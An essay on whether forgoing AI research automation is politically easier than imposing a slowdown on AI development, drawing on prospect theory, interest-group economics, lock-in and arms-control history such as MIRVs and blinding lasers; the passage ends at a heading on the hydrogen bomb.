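# Is Forgoing Acceleration Politically Easier Than Imposing a Technological Slowdown?

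## What separates forgoing acceleration from imposing a slowdown?

Societies sometimes hold a technology back, either early, by forgoing something nobody relies on yet, or late, by cutting back something already in use. Whether acting early is politically easier has become a pressing question in artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do part of the work of developing better ones, and lawmakers could still try to limit how far that goes.

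Suppose one AI laboratory could hand its research over to its own AI systems but chooses not to, and its staff go on designing and training models about as fast as they did last year. A regulator orders a second laboratory to train half as many models as it did last year. Both will end up with less capable AI than they might have had, but only the second has to cut back what it was already doing, which leaves it with idle machines, cancelled projects and customers waiting for a model that isn't coming.

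The two laboratories are also hard to compare because they differ in who restrains them. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can take up alone, from collective restraint, in which several developers slow down because of an agreement or a regulator. A fair test would therefore compare two laws, one that forbids laboratories to hand their research over to AI and one that tells them to train fewer models.

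### Four kinds of restraint

A *refusal* is a decision not to adopt a technology that is not yet in regular use. A *freeze* lets existing uses continue but permits no new ones. A *slowdown* cuts the pace or extent of an activity below its present level, and a *removal* ends an established use altogether. Slowdowns and removals both take away something people already have, so both are called *reversals* here. The later cases, from weapons, biology, energy, transport and finance, fall into these four kinds, though some shift from one kind to another.

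Everyday talk about "slowing down AI" doesn't distinguish between these kinds. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three commonly discussed tools: taxes on tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process), moratoriums on data centres, and six-month pauses in training. A moratorium that stops only new construction is a freeze, since existing data centres keep running. A token tax applies to current uses of AI, so it is a slowdown if it reduces them. A six-month pause removes training for as long as it lasts. Each tool would face different opponents, with different things to lose.

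### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, AI progress runs at 1 unit a year, and letting AI do the research would raise it to 3. If a law caps the pace at 1, the country forgoes 2 units of progress a year, but its current pace doesn't drop. In a second country, automating research isn't possible and progress also runs at 1 unit a year. If a law cuts that pace to 0.5, the country loses half a unit of progress a year.

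After five years, the country with the cap has 5 units of progress where it could have had 15, and the country with the cut has 2.5 where it could have had 5, so the cap forgoes four times as much progress. But the cap left the existing rate of progress unchanged, while the cut halved it. If political opposition depended on the total progress lost, the cap would be harder to pass. The idea that forgoing acceleration is easier assumes that, for psychological and financial reasons, people fight harder over what they have than over what they might have had.

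The bet depends on when the law arrives. Write *p* for the pace on the day the rule takes effect, *q* for the pace that full automation would allow, and *c* for the cap, with *c* no higher than *q*. The rule takes away *p* − *c* if the present pace is above the cap, and nothing otherwise. It forgoes *q* minus whichever is larger, *p* or *c*. With *q* at 3 and the cap at 1:

| Pace when the rule arrives | Pace taken away | Further gain forgone | What the rule is |
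|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Forgoing acceleration |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | A slowdown that also forgoes a further gain |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | A slowdown |

In every row, the two middle columns add up to 2 and the wording of the law is the same. Waiting changes only how much of the cost falls on things people already have.

### Whose baseline?

The table depends on agreement about the present pace, which is disputed for AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that an independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent speedup as of August. Both statements may be true, given the months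 they cover. But a cap at the pace of spring 2026 would be a slowdown if Amodei is right about the summer, and would merely forgo acceleration if the index still describes the present.

Forgoing acceleration may be harder when investors already expect it, a problem the earlier invented numbers hide by starting from a steady pace. Suppose that progress ran at 1 unit last year and 1.2 this year, and that investors have paid for data centres on the expectation of 1.4. A cap at 1.2 would take away nothing that anyone has had, but the investors would still count it as a loss because they expected 1.4. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a similar acceleration, in which the length of task that AI models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If an industry has already priced in acceleration, a rule against going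 faster may meet much of the same resistance as a rule to slow down.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses yet another baseline, listing valuable technologies whose research or uptake seems to be far slower "than it could be" because of worries about safety or ethics. Its examples include nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccine trials. The list is useful evidence that restraint is common, but it can't show which kind of restraint is easier, because refused technologies and deliberately slowed ones both fall short of what was possible.

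### Refusing a thing and refusing speed

In most historical cases, societies refused a technology itself. A country that forbids human cloning has no cloned humans, and anyone can say what the ban covers. A society that forgoes acceleration still gets better AI at about the rate it is used to, and turns down only a means of getting it sooner.

That should help the politics in one way, since a supporter of the rule need not oppose AI or even progress in AI. Fist and Khan go further and argue that a temporary limit on automating AI research need not slow innovation as a whole, because the researchers and computers could be used to spread existing AI to other fields. But it also makes the politics harder, because a refused product is usually separate from the products already on sale, whereas the AI that would speed up research may be the same model that already writes software for customers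 and for the laboratory itself. A ban would then have to block one use of the model while allowing the other.

Few historical cases aim at the speed of technological development itself. Grace mentions one from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged to limit how much published nuclear research could help Germany. But this reversed the established scientific practice of open publication, and wartime is a poor guide to ordinary politics. The historical record therefore informs the question of forgoing acceleration mostly by analogy, since most cases involve refusing particular technologies rather than refusing to speed up their development.

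### What AI laboratories would be forgoing

*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. Dean Ball's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the work as finding optimizations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. Much of it is software engineering. Anthropic divides the work into engineering, which covers writing code and running the machines, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting their results. A finer breakdown by the research group Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Automation is a matter of degree, and some has already happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that by August Claude led 26% of the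 company's research and development work, with people supervising.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research *automatable* once AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Research is *automated* only when laboratories actually use AI that way, which slow adoption or regulation can delay. A rule that forgoes acceleration has to operate between these two stages. There is nothing to forbid until research is automatable, and once laboratories have automated it, the rule would remove something they already use.

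*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Writers disagree about how much of the loop must run without people for the term to apply. Anthropic's essay reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also counts weaker loops that still involve people, and finds that these are arguably already at work. Under the narrower definition, a ban would forgo something no laboratory has, whereas a ban on every loop in which AI helps improve AI would remove tools that engineers use every day.

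Nor does a loop have to run away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that evidence of AI assisting research does not establish that the assistance reinforces itself, or that the process could sustain itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given level of capability takes less computing power to train, and let *C* be AI capability. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms along two paths. Directly, they tend to make the next discovery harder, because the easy ideas have gone. Indirectly, they make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Writing *Ȧ* for the rate at which algorithms improve, progress speeds itself up, with no additional researchers or computers,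 when

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

If, to use invented values, the direct term is 0.4 and the two indirect terms are 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the growth rate gradually falls. If the effect of AI capability on research doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, the sum becomes 1.2 and growth feeds on itself. A rule against AI-run research would hold down that effect. An order to train fewer models would instead act on the supply of new models.

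In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) arrived, and that it is rising. They stress that both figures are very uncertain. If the figures are right, AI is already helping research, but the self-sustaining acceleration has not started and could still be forgone.

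*Pacing* is the deliberate management of the speed of frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) without stopping it. The word spread in July 2026 through an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that reprints the text, attributes part of the letter's success to choosing "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". The letter also describes companies under pressure not to "unilaterally slow that acceleration". On a strict reading of that phrase, a country could slow the acceleration and its progress would still get faster every year.

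Pacing can mean either forgoing acceleration or slowing down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines it as choosing how fast development proceeds, and complains that nobody knows what it would involve in practice. Anthropic tried two measures in November. It promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The delay is a slowdown. The wait is closer to forgoing acceleration, though a laboratory used to putting each new model to work immediately could fairly call it a slowdown too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over that research, and that the six-week delay would postpone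 dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians from an uncertain model, and they compare a repeated measure with a single one, but the delay gave up more present activity for a shorter estimated postponement.

### What "politically easier" means

The suspicion that people accept forgoing acceleration more readily than imposing a slowdown predates the letter. Grace observed in 2022 that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular principle among people who worried about extinction from AI, while proposals to actively slow AI down had met with dismissal or silence. She offered this as her impression of one part of a large community. It also concerns opinion among people who already feared AI, which is very different from a vote in a legislature.

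People may also have preferred not speeding up AI to slowing it down because they would rather restrain themselves than restrain others. As Grace describes it, not speeding up AI mostly meant not giving it one's own career or money, while slowing it down meant getting in the way of someone else's project, which she notes feels adversarial. A law against AI-run research would restrain others just as a law against training models would. Both laws also face an objection Grace collected, that reckless developers will get there first if careful ones hold back, since a laboratory that declines to automate its research can lose to a rival that automates.

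Historical cases can test the idea better than impressions can, provided "easier" is defined in a way that can be checked. One restraint is politically easier than another if governments or other rule-makers are more likely to adopt it, adopt it sooner after someone seriously proposes it, make fewer concessions to get it (such as exemptions, compensation and long transition periods), and keep it longer. A restraint can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a freeze may pass quickly because it exempts everyone already in the business, which is a large concession. A removal may take thirty years to win but then last, because the industry that would have fought to repeal it has gone.

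None of the four shows whether a restraint was wise or changed anything. Grace points out that nobody builds a machine with no value, and a treaty against such a machine would pass immediately and last forever. A refusal therefore counts as evidence only if someone with money or power wanted what was refused. It is the strongest evidence when they wanted it about as much as the owners of an established technology wanted to keep theirs.

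## Why would refusal be easier than reversal?

Suppose one company wants to introduce a new technology as much as another wants to keep an old one. If a government still finds it easier to stop the first company, something other than the size of the stakes must explain it. Psychologists have looked for the explanation in how people weigh losses and change, while economists have looked at who organises politically and how investment builds up around a technology. Most of these mechanisms favour refusal, but often only under certain conditions, and several other forces work against it.

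### Losses and the status quo

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. It needs a reference point, and Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally use one such as the status quo, so they think about changes in their wealth and seldom about the total. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea. A change of size *x* has the value

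*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent is below 1 because each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. Both are medians from 25 graduate students who made long series of choices between gambles and sure sums. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win was at least $202.

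Even with a coefficient of 2.25, the cap is harder to accept than the cut in the earlier example of two hypothetical countries. The cap forgoes 2 units of progress a year, and the cut takes away half a unit. If half a unit counts as 1, the cut is a loss of 1 and weighs 2.25, while the cap forgoes a gain of 4, which weighs 4^0.88, or about 3.4. On this formula, forgoing a gain hurts less than suffering a loss only if the gain is less than about 2.5 times as large as the loss.

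Later estimates shrink the advantage further. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares a coefficient of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries with coefficients of 1.49 to 1.73 from 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues found a coefficient above both but below 2.25. At 1.31, a forgone gain 1.4 times as large as the loss would hurt at least as much. Loss aversion therefore makes refusal easier when the stakes are roughly equal, but a large enough promised gain can outweigh it.

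*Status quo bias* is a preference for whatever arrangement already exists. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students. Some saw a list of new options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the current arrangement. One question asked students to act as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000, even though the information about what everyone needed was the same in both cases.

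Pooling the multiple-choice questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated how much an option gains from being the status quo. Its share of choices was 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times the share it would have won on a neutral list. An option competing against the status quo got only 0.83 times its neutral share. Applied to a vote on a technology, their equations give:

| Support if voters started from scratch | Support as a new proposal | Support once in use |
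|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 42% |
| 45% | 37% | 54% |
| 70% | 58% | 75% |

A majority would refuse the technology in the middle row if it were new and keep it if it were already there. That happens whenever support from scratch lies between about 40% and 60%. Outside that range, the order of events changes the margin but not the result. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered a similar calculation about incumbent politicians only as a metaphor, and this table deserves the same caution because it is based on students' answers to hypothetical questions. They also found that the bias was weaker when people had strong preferences, so it probably affects onlookers more than owners or campaigners.

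The pattern appears in real decisions. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed health plans in a given year. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43% of staff who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old standard plan, compared with 23% of recent enrollees, who had no earlier choice to stick to. But when the same insurer offered a cheaper version of the old plan, several hundred people who had shown little interest in the unfamiliar alternatives switched to it in a single year. This suggests that people give up an established arrangement more readily when the replacement resembles it.

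*Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with 311 American participants in one experiment and 316 in another, found strong support for the bias in three of the four original scenarios it retested. The exception was a choice of car colour.

### Acts and omissions

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a vaccine that could kill some of the children who received it. Many would not vaccinate even though the disease was more likely to kill. In a 1992 study, they used scenarios where change would happen unless someone acted to stop it, and people still leaned towards inaction. Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be reluctance to act.

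Omission bias matters for refusal because banning a new technology is an act. If the law requires approval before sale, as it does for medicines, a government can keep a product out by doing nothing. But if products can be sold unless a law prohibits them, legislators have to pass a law to refuse one, just as they would to remove it. Omission bias therefore helps refusal only under a system of prior approval, while it consistently hinders removal, which nearly always requires an act.

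### Who turns up to fight

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If ten firms each earn $50 million a year from a process that costs 100 million people $10 a year each, the public loses twice what the firms gain. But each firm has reason to spend millions defending the process, while each member of the public has only $10 a year at stake and would benefit from other people's campaigning without contributing to it.

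Before the process exists, nobody earns the $50 million. The firms that would earn it may not have been founded, and their founders may not know they will be among the ten. A refusal at that stage faces weak opposition, and existing businesses that fear new competitors may even support it. This advantage mostly disappears when the firms that would adopt the process are large and established, because they already have money, lobbyists and a good idea of what they stand to gain.

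Owners will fight to keep a technology or privilege even when it no longer earns them unusual profits. Tullock (1975) explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap*. According to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, his main example was the taxi medallion, a permit that cities issue in limited numbers. Suppose a free permit lets its owner earn an extra $50,000 a year. If investors want a 5% return, the permit will sell for $1 million. The first owner keeps that million, and the buyer earns the same 5% that any other investment would have given. If the city then abolishes permits, the buyer loses the full million without ever having had a windfall.

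The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, reported that one New York taxi medallion sold for $1.26 million, and noted that buyers had paid in advance for the future value of scarcity.

If ending the privilege benefits everyone else by more than the owners lose, the gains could fund a buyout, but Munger (2018) argues in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* that nobody can credibly promise to pay. Owners who give up their privilege first have nothing left to bargain with. Australian taxi owners had reason to worry about this. The Conversation's *Taxi driver compensation for Uber is unfair and poorly implemented* reported that licences in Sydney peaked at about A$425,000 in 2011, and after ride-hailing companies arrived, the state offered A$20,000 per licence, up to A$40,000 per owner. In New York, *Distressed Drivers* describes medallion owners who lost their cases in state and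 federal courts, though the city later set up a relief programme.

The taxi cases also show that owners can lose when competition cuts the value of their licences. Ride-hailing did this, and it did not require a legislature to buy the owners out. The trap makes a planned reversal difficult, but a competitor with a better substitute can force a reversal.

The owner's loss depends on what they paid, and people often pay before a technology is in use. Investors who have already paid for faster AI progress are therefore in much the same position as the second medallion owner.

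A limit on the number of permits is also a freeze, and it has enriched existing permit holders. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) discusses compensation and grandfathering, which exempts existing users, as ways to deal with people who lose from legal change. Grandfathering can win existing owners' support as well as soften their opposition, because a ban on new entrants protects them from competition.

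### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is the growth of investment, habits and interests that makes a technology hard to give up. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled one source of it in 1989. In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all buyers prefer design A by 2 points and half prefer design B by 2 points. Each purchase of a design makes it 0.1 points more attractive to the next buyer, because there are more spare parts, mechanics and experienced users. If A gets more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 points. From then on, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B choose A, and the lead keeps growing.

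A design can get ahead because of which users happened to come first, so the one that wins need not be the better one. Once it has won, no single user gains by switching. A government that wants to remove it has to move most users at once, or subsidise the alternative until it has enough users to last without the subsidy.

In 2000, Gregory Unruh extended the argument from single products to whole systems and called the problem *carbon lock-in*. Fossil fuels come with refineries, roads, power grids, trained engineers, regulators and tax revenue, and each of these makes the others more valuable. A replacement for the petrol engine therefore also has to compete with the existing network of filling stations.

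Lock-in helps refusal in two ways. A technology is easiest to stop before anyone uses it, and the technology it would replace already has a lead. But the new technology can build its own lead elsewhere. If one country refuses design B while its neighbours buy it in large numbers, B keeps improving, and the country gives up more each year by refusing it.

### What makes refusal harder

An early ban may be easy to pass but lack supporters. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the *dilemma of control*. Nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and by the time the effects are obvious, the technology is too embedded to control easily. In his example, a government could easily have changed the motor car's design or use in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution that would have justified doing so. *Social Control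 of Technological Risks* adds that the later obstacle is partly political, because groups with an interest in the technology have formed by then.

Collingridge's dilemma separates how often people seriously try to restrain a technology from how often they succeed when they try. Suppose, as an invented example, that serious campaigns arise against 5% of new technologies and half of them succeed, while campaigns arise against 50% of harmful established technologies and a tenth of them succeed. An attempt at refusal is then five times as likely to succeed as an attempt at reversal, yet only 2.5% of the new technologies are refused, while 5% of the harmful established ones are reversed. We therefore can't tell which is easier by counting successful restraints. The success rate among serious attempts is a better measure.

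Collingridge saw little hope in better prediction and recommended technologies that stay easy to correct. That would give a government a third option, to allow a technology on a small scale and avoid the investments that make it expensive to remove.

New technologies face few opposing campaigns because they have no victims yet. A worker with asbestos disease can testify before a legislature and join an association of other victims, but someone whom an unbuilt product would have injured doesn't know it. Promoters can promise that the product will be cheap and safe, and nobody has a record of its use to prove them wrong. But critics can exaggerate too, since nobody can check a predicted catastrophe either. Which side benefits more from this ignorance probably depends on whether the public already has a frightening comparison in mind.

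Rivals make both refusal and reversal harder, but they can also take away one advantage of refusal, which is that it doesn't usually feel like a loss. When a rival adopts a technology that a country has declined, people may start to compare their position with the rival's and feel that they are falling behind. Loss aversion then makes them less willing to keep refusing. Reversal usually feels like a loss already, so a rival only makes that loss feel larger.

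### How a majority can reject its own interest

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a bias towards the status quo can arise among voters who are fully rational and are not averse to loss or risk. They wrote about trade, but the argument applies to any change whose winners are hard to identify in advance.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 voters, 40 work in a sector that would gain from a reform and 60 in a sector it would hurt. If the reform passes, everyone in the first sector gains 0.2. Of the 60 in the second, 20 move to the first and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 lose 0.2. The economy gains 4 overall, and if everyone knew their own fate, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

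The 60 people in the second sector don't know which of them will be able to move. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, for an expected result of

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067.

All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40 although 60 people would have been glad of it.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that harms most of them. In a second example, 10 voters are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose about 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so all 100 vote for the reform. Voters learn from this mistake, because the losers discover who they are and can repeal the reform. But when voters reject a reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds next time.

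The first example favors refusal when the reform introduces a technology. People who would have benefited from the technology vote against it, and the refusal lasts because it keeps voters from seeing evidence that might change their minds. When the reform removes a technology, the same arithmetic hinders reversal, because people who would have found better work in the replacement industry vote to protect the old one. Fernandez and Rodrik's model therefore supports the idea that refusal is easier than reversal, provided voters face the choice. A technology that can arrive through the market without a vote may be in use before voters are asked about it.

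The sure winners could in principle pay the others to agree. In the first example, the sure winners gain 8 in total and the others expect to lose 4, so the winners could cover that loss and still come out ahead. But after the vote, the 60 people who turned out to be winners would have a majority and a motive to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore treat promised compensation as unreliable, for much the same reason as Munger.

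The economist Anne Krueger suggested that the public sympathises more with losers it can identify, which may be a psychological reason why refusal is easier. People can identify the workers who will lose their jobs when a technology is removed, but nobody can name those who would have had jobs if a refused technology had gone ahead.

Uncertainty alone doesn't reliably favor refusal. Ciccone's 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, under the same title, *Resistance to Reform*, showed that in their own model uncertainty can also help a reform pass and survive. Workers can always stay where they are, so uncertainty gives them a chance of a large gain with a limited loss. Those who move pay the cost of moving once, and afterwards they vote to keep the reform because going back would waste what they spent.

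Only the effect of adaptation survives Ciccone's criticism. Once people have retrained, moved or invested because of a change, they defend it. Fernandez and Rodrik give examples from South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where business opposed trade liberalisation beforehand and became its firmest supporter afterwards. Adaptation therefore makes a technology harder to reverse than to refuse, whatever voters knew at the start. It should also make a completed removal last, since people adapt to the absence of a technology too.

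### Predictions for the cases

These mechanisms lead to five predictions that the cases from weapons, biology, energy, transport and finance can test.

1. Among serious attempts, refusal should succeed more often where no industry exists yet. Its advantage should shrink where established firms want the technology and have already paid for it. If refusals succeed just as often against rich, organised industries, then interests matter less than Olson and Tullock thought.

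2. Reversal should need visible harm, a substitute or compensation. Visible harm gives the public a reason to organise, a close substitute lets users keep most of what they had, and compensation reduces the owners' loss. A removal that succeeded with none of the three would be strong evidence against the theory.

3. A freeze should pass more easily than a removal, and some existing owners should support it.

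4. Refusal should be easiest where a technology needs permission before anyone can use it, because a government can then refuse by doing nothing.

5. A refusal should weaken when rivals adopt the technology and do well out of it. A removal should be hardest to defend just after it takes effect, and safer once owners have moved their money and users have found something else.

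## Are new weapons easier to ban than existing ones?

Washington and Moscow tried both kinds of restraint on *MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), nuclear warheads that are carried on a single missile and can each be sent to a different target. In 1969 they could have forgone MIRVs before either had deployed any. In 1993 they signed a treaty to remove them from land-based missiles. Both attempts failed, but the second got further, contrary to what the case for early refusal implies.

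### Missiles with many warheads

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Putting several warheads on one missile cost much less than building several missiles, and the extra warheads could overwhelm the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences that the Soviet Union soon began building around Moscow. But MIRVs gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left. With ten per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

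A ban had to come early, while each country could still verify it by using satellites and radar to detect flight tests. Once a country had tested enough and loaded its missiles, only on-site inspectors could count the warheads, and the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) therefore describes the first months of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1969 as a "unique window of opportunity". The United States had begun flight tests in August 1968. By June 1969 it had conducted seven on Minuteman, its main land-based missile, and had scheduled 21 more over the following year.

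Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their arsenals where they were, with no MIRVs and no ABM defences. Nixon forbade him to put this to the Soviets. When formal talks opened in April 1970, the White House offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and added a demand for on-site inspection so that the Soviets would refuse. They replied with a proposal to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The American ban on testing would have kept the Soviet Union from learning how to build a MIRV, while the Soviet proposal would have given it time to catch up.

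Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the decision in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay for Time. He wrote that in the climate of the Vietnam War the administration was reluctant to give up "the one strategic offensive program that was funded", and that it doubted Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones. He also said the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. This is hard to believe, because Kieninger shows that the White House had told its own negotiators not to raise the subject.

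Michael Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that MIRVs were not banned mainly because the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and the United States had embraced plans to strike an enemy's weapons. He thinks domestic politics mattered less, because Nixon was willing to offend the same hawks over China and missile defence. But William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, doubted that Nixon could have forced a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on ABMs past the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

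The 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, but the administration estimated that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads to the Soviets' 3,700. That lead was brief, as the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

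This was a late attempt to forgo MIRVs. Neither country had deployed any, but the Pentagon had been paying for them for four years, Congress was unwilling to fund an alternative, and the programme already had defenders.

By January 1993 the Cold War was over, and the first President Bush had called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". That month he and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but not on submarine-launched ones. Russia had a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States did. Boese (2002) explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that Russia would therefore have had to scrap its land-based MIRVs and buy many expensive single-warhead missiles to keep level.

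Ratification of START II took seven years. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, approved it in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*, but the Russian legislation allowed the treaty to take effect only if the United States approved a package of agreements, including some on missile defence. Congress never voted on the whole package. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia said the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, and the treaty that replaced it did not ban MIRVs.

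The United States later removed the MIRVs from its land-based missiles unilaterally, completing the work in Montana in June 2014, as Pampe reports in *Malmstrom completes final Minuteman III configuration*. That removal may not last either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the Air Force test-launched a Minuteman with two re-entry vehicles soon afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* notes that similar tests took place while the treaty was in force, and that officials had not said whether they would put the extra warheads back.

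The attempt to remove MIRVs after they had been deployed led to a signed treaty and favourable votes in both the United States and Russia, whereas the earlier attempt to prevent their deployment never led to a serious offer. MIRVs were far more entrenched in 1993 than in 1969, but the rivalry that made them valuable had faded, and that seems to have mattered more.

### Refusals that gave up little

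Governments have banned several weapons before any army relied on them. The best known is the blinding laser. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. At least one company, China's state arms maker Norinco, was advertising a portable laser of this kind in 1995. Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had ever used one in armed conflict.

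The protocol still lets armies use lasers to aim weapons, even if a beam accidentally blinds someone. It also allows "dazzlers", which blind temporarily, and lasers that kill. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say that blinding lasers would undoubtedly have been useful in war. But armies can still use dazzlers to stop enemy soldiers from seeing, so the ban took away only the option of making that blindness permanent.

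Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Crootof disagreed. She combined her own study of past bans with one by the legal scholar Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that favour a ban's success. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective or other means can do the same job, and if the ban is narrow enough that everyone knows what it covers. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions, but by her count autonomous weapons met only one, an active public campaign.

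Two of the conditions concern timing, and they tend to conflict. A ban is more likely to work if armed forces have not yet adopted the weapon, and also if the weapon isn't novel and people understand its effects. Blinding lasers met both conditions because military lasers were familiar but nobody had fielded this type. Few weapons will meet both, because armies usually learn what a weapon does by using it, an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

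The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military use of the seabed, but the United States refused because it had sensors there for detecting submarines. Nuclear weapons on the seabed would have added little to what submarines already provided, since a submarine can carry the same warheads and also move. The sensors were both more useful than the banned weapons and already in place, so this case doesn't show whether usefulness or timing explains why the treaty allowed them.

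The 1977 convention on environmental warfare forbids hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". It almost entirely covered weapons that did not yet exist. American aircraft had seeded clouds over Laos from 1967 to 1972 to muddy North Vietnamese supply routes, with doubtful results, but no military could steer a storm or set off an earthquake. Scharre and Lamberth again credit the forbidden weapons with real military value, though it's hard to see how anyone could know that when nobody had built one.

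An older set of bans came at roughly the same stage in each weapon's development. At The Hague in 1899, governments prohibited three weapons that Scharre and Lamberth class as emerging technologies: shells filled with poison gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand inside the body. Only the ban on expanding bullets held, even though they were the only one of the three that an army already used. British troops had fired them in India. Aircraft turned out to be too valuable to keep out of war, and Germany got round the gas ban in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters, which the text didn't mention. Expanding bullets are better than ordinary ones at stopping an attacker, which is why police forces use them, but ordinary bullets are nearly as useful to armies, so armies lost little by giving up the expanding kind.

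### The hydrogen bomb

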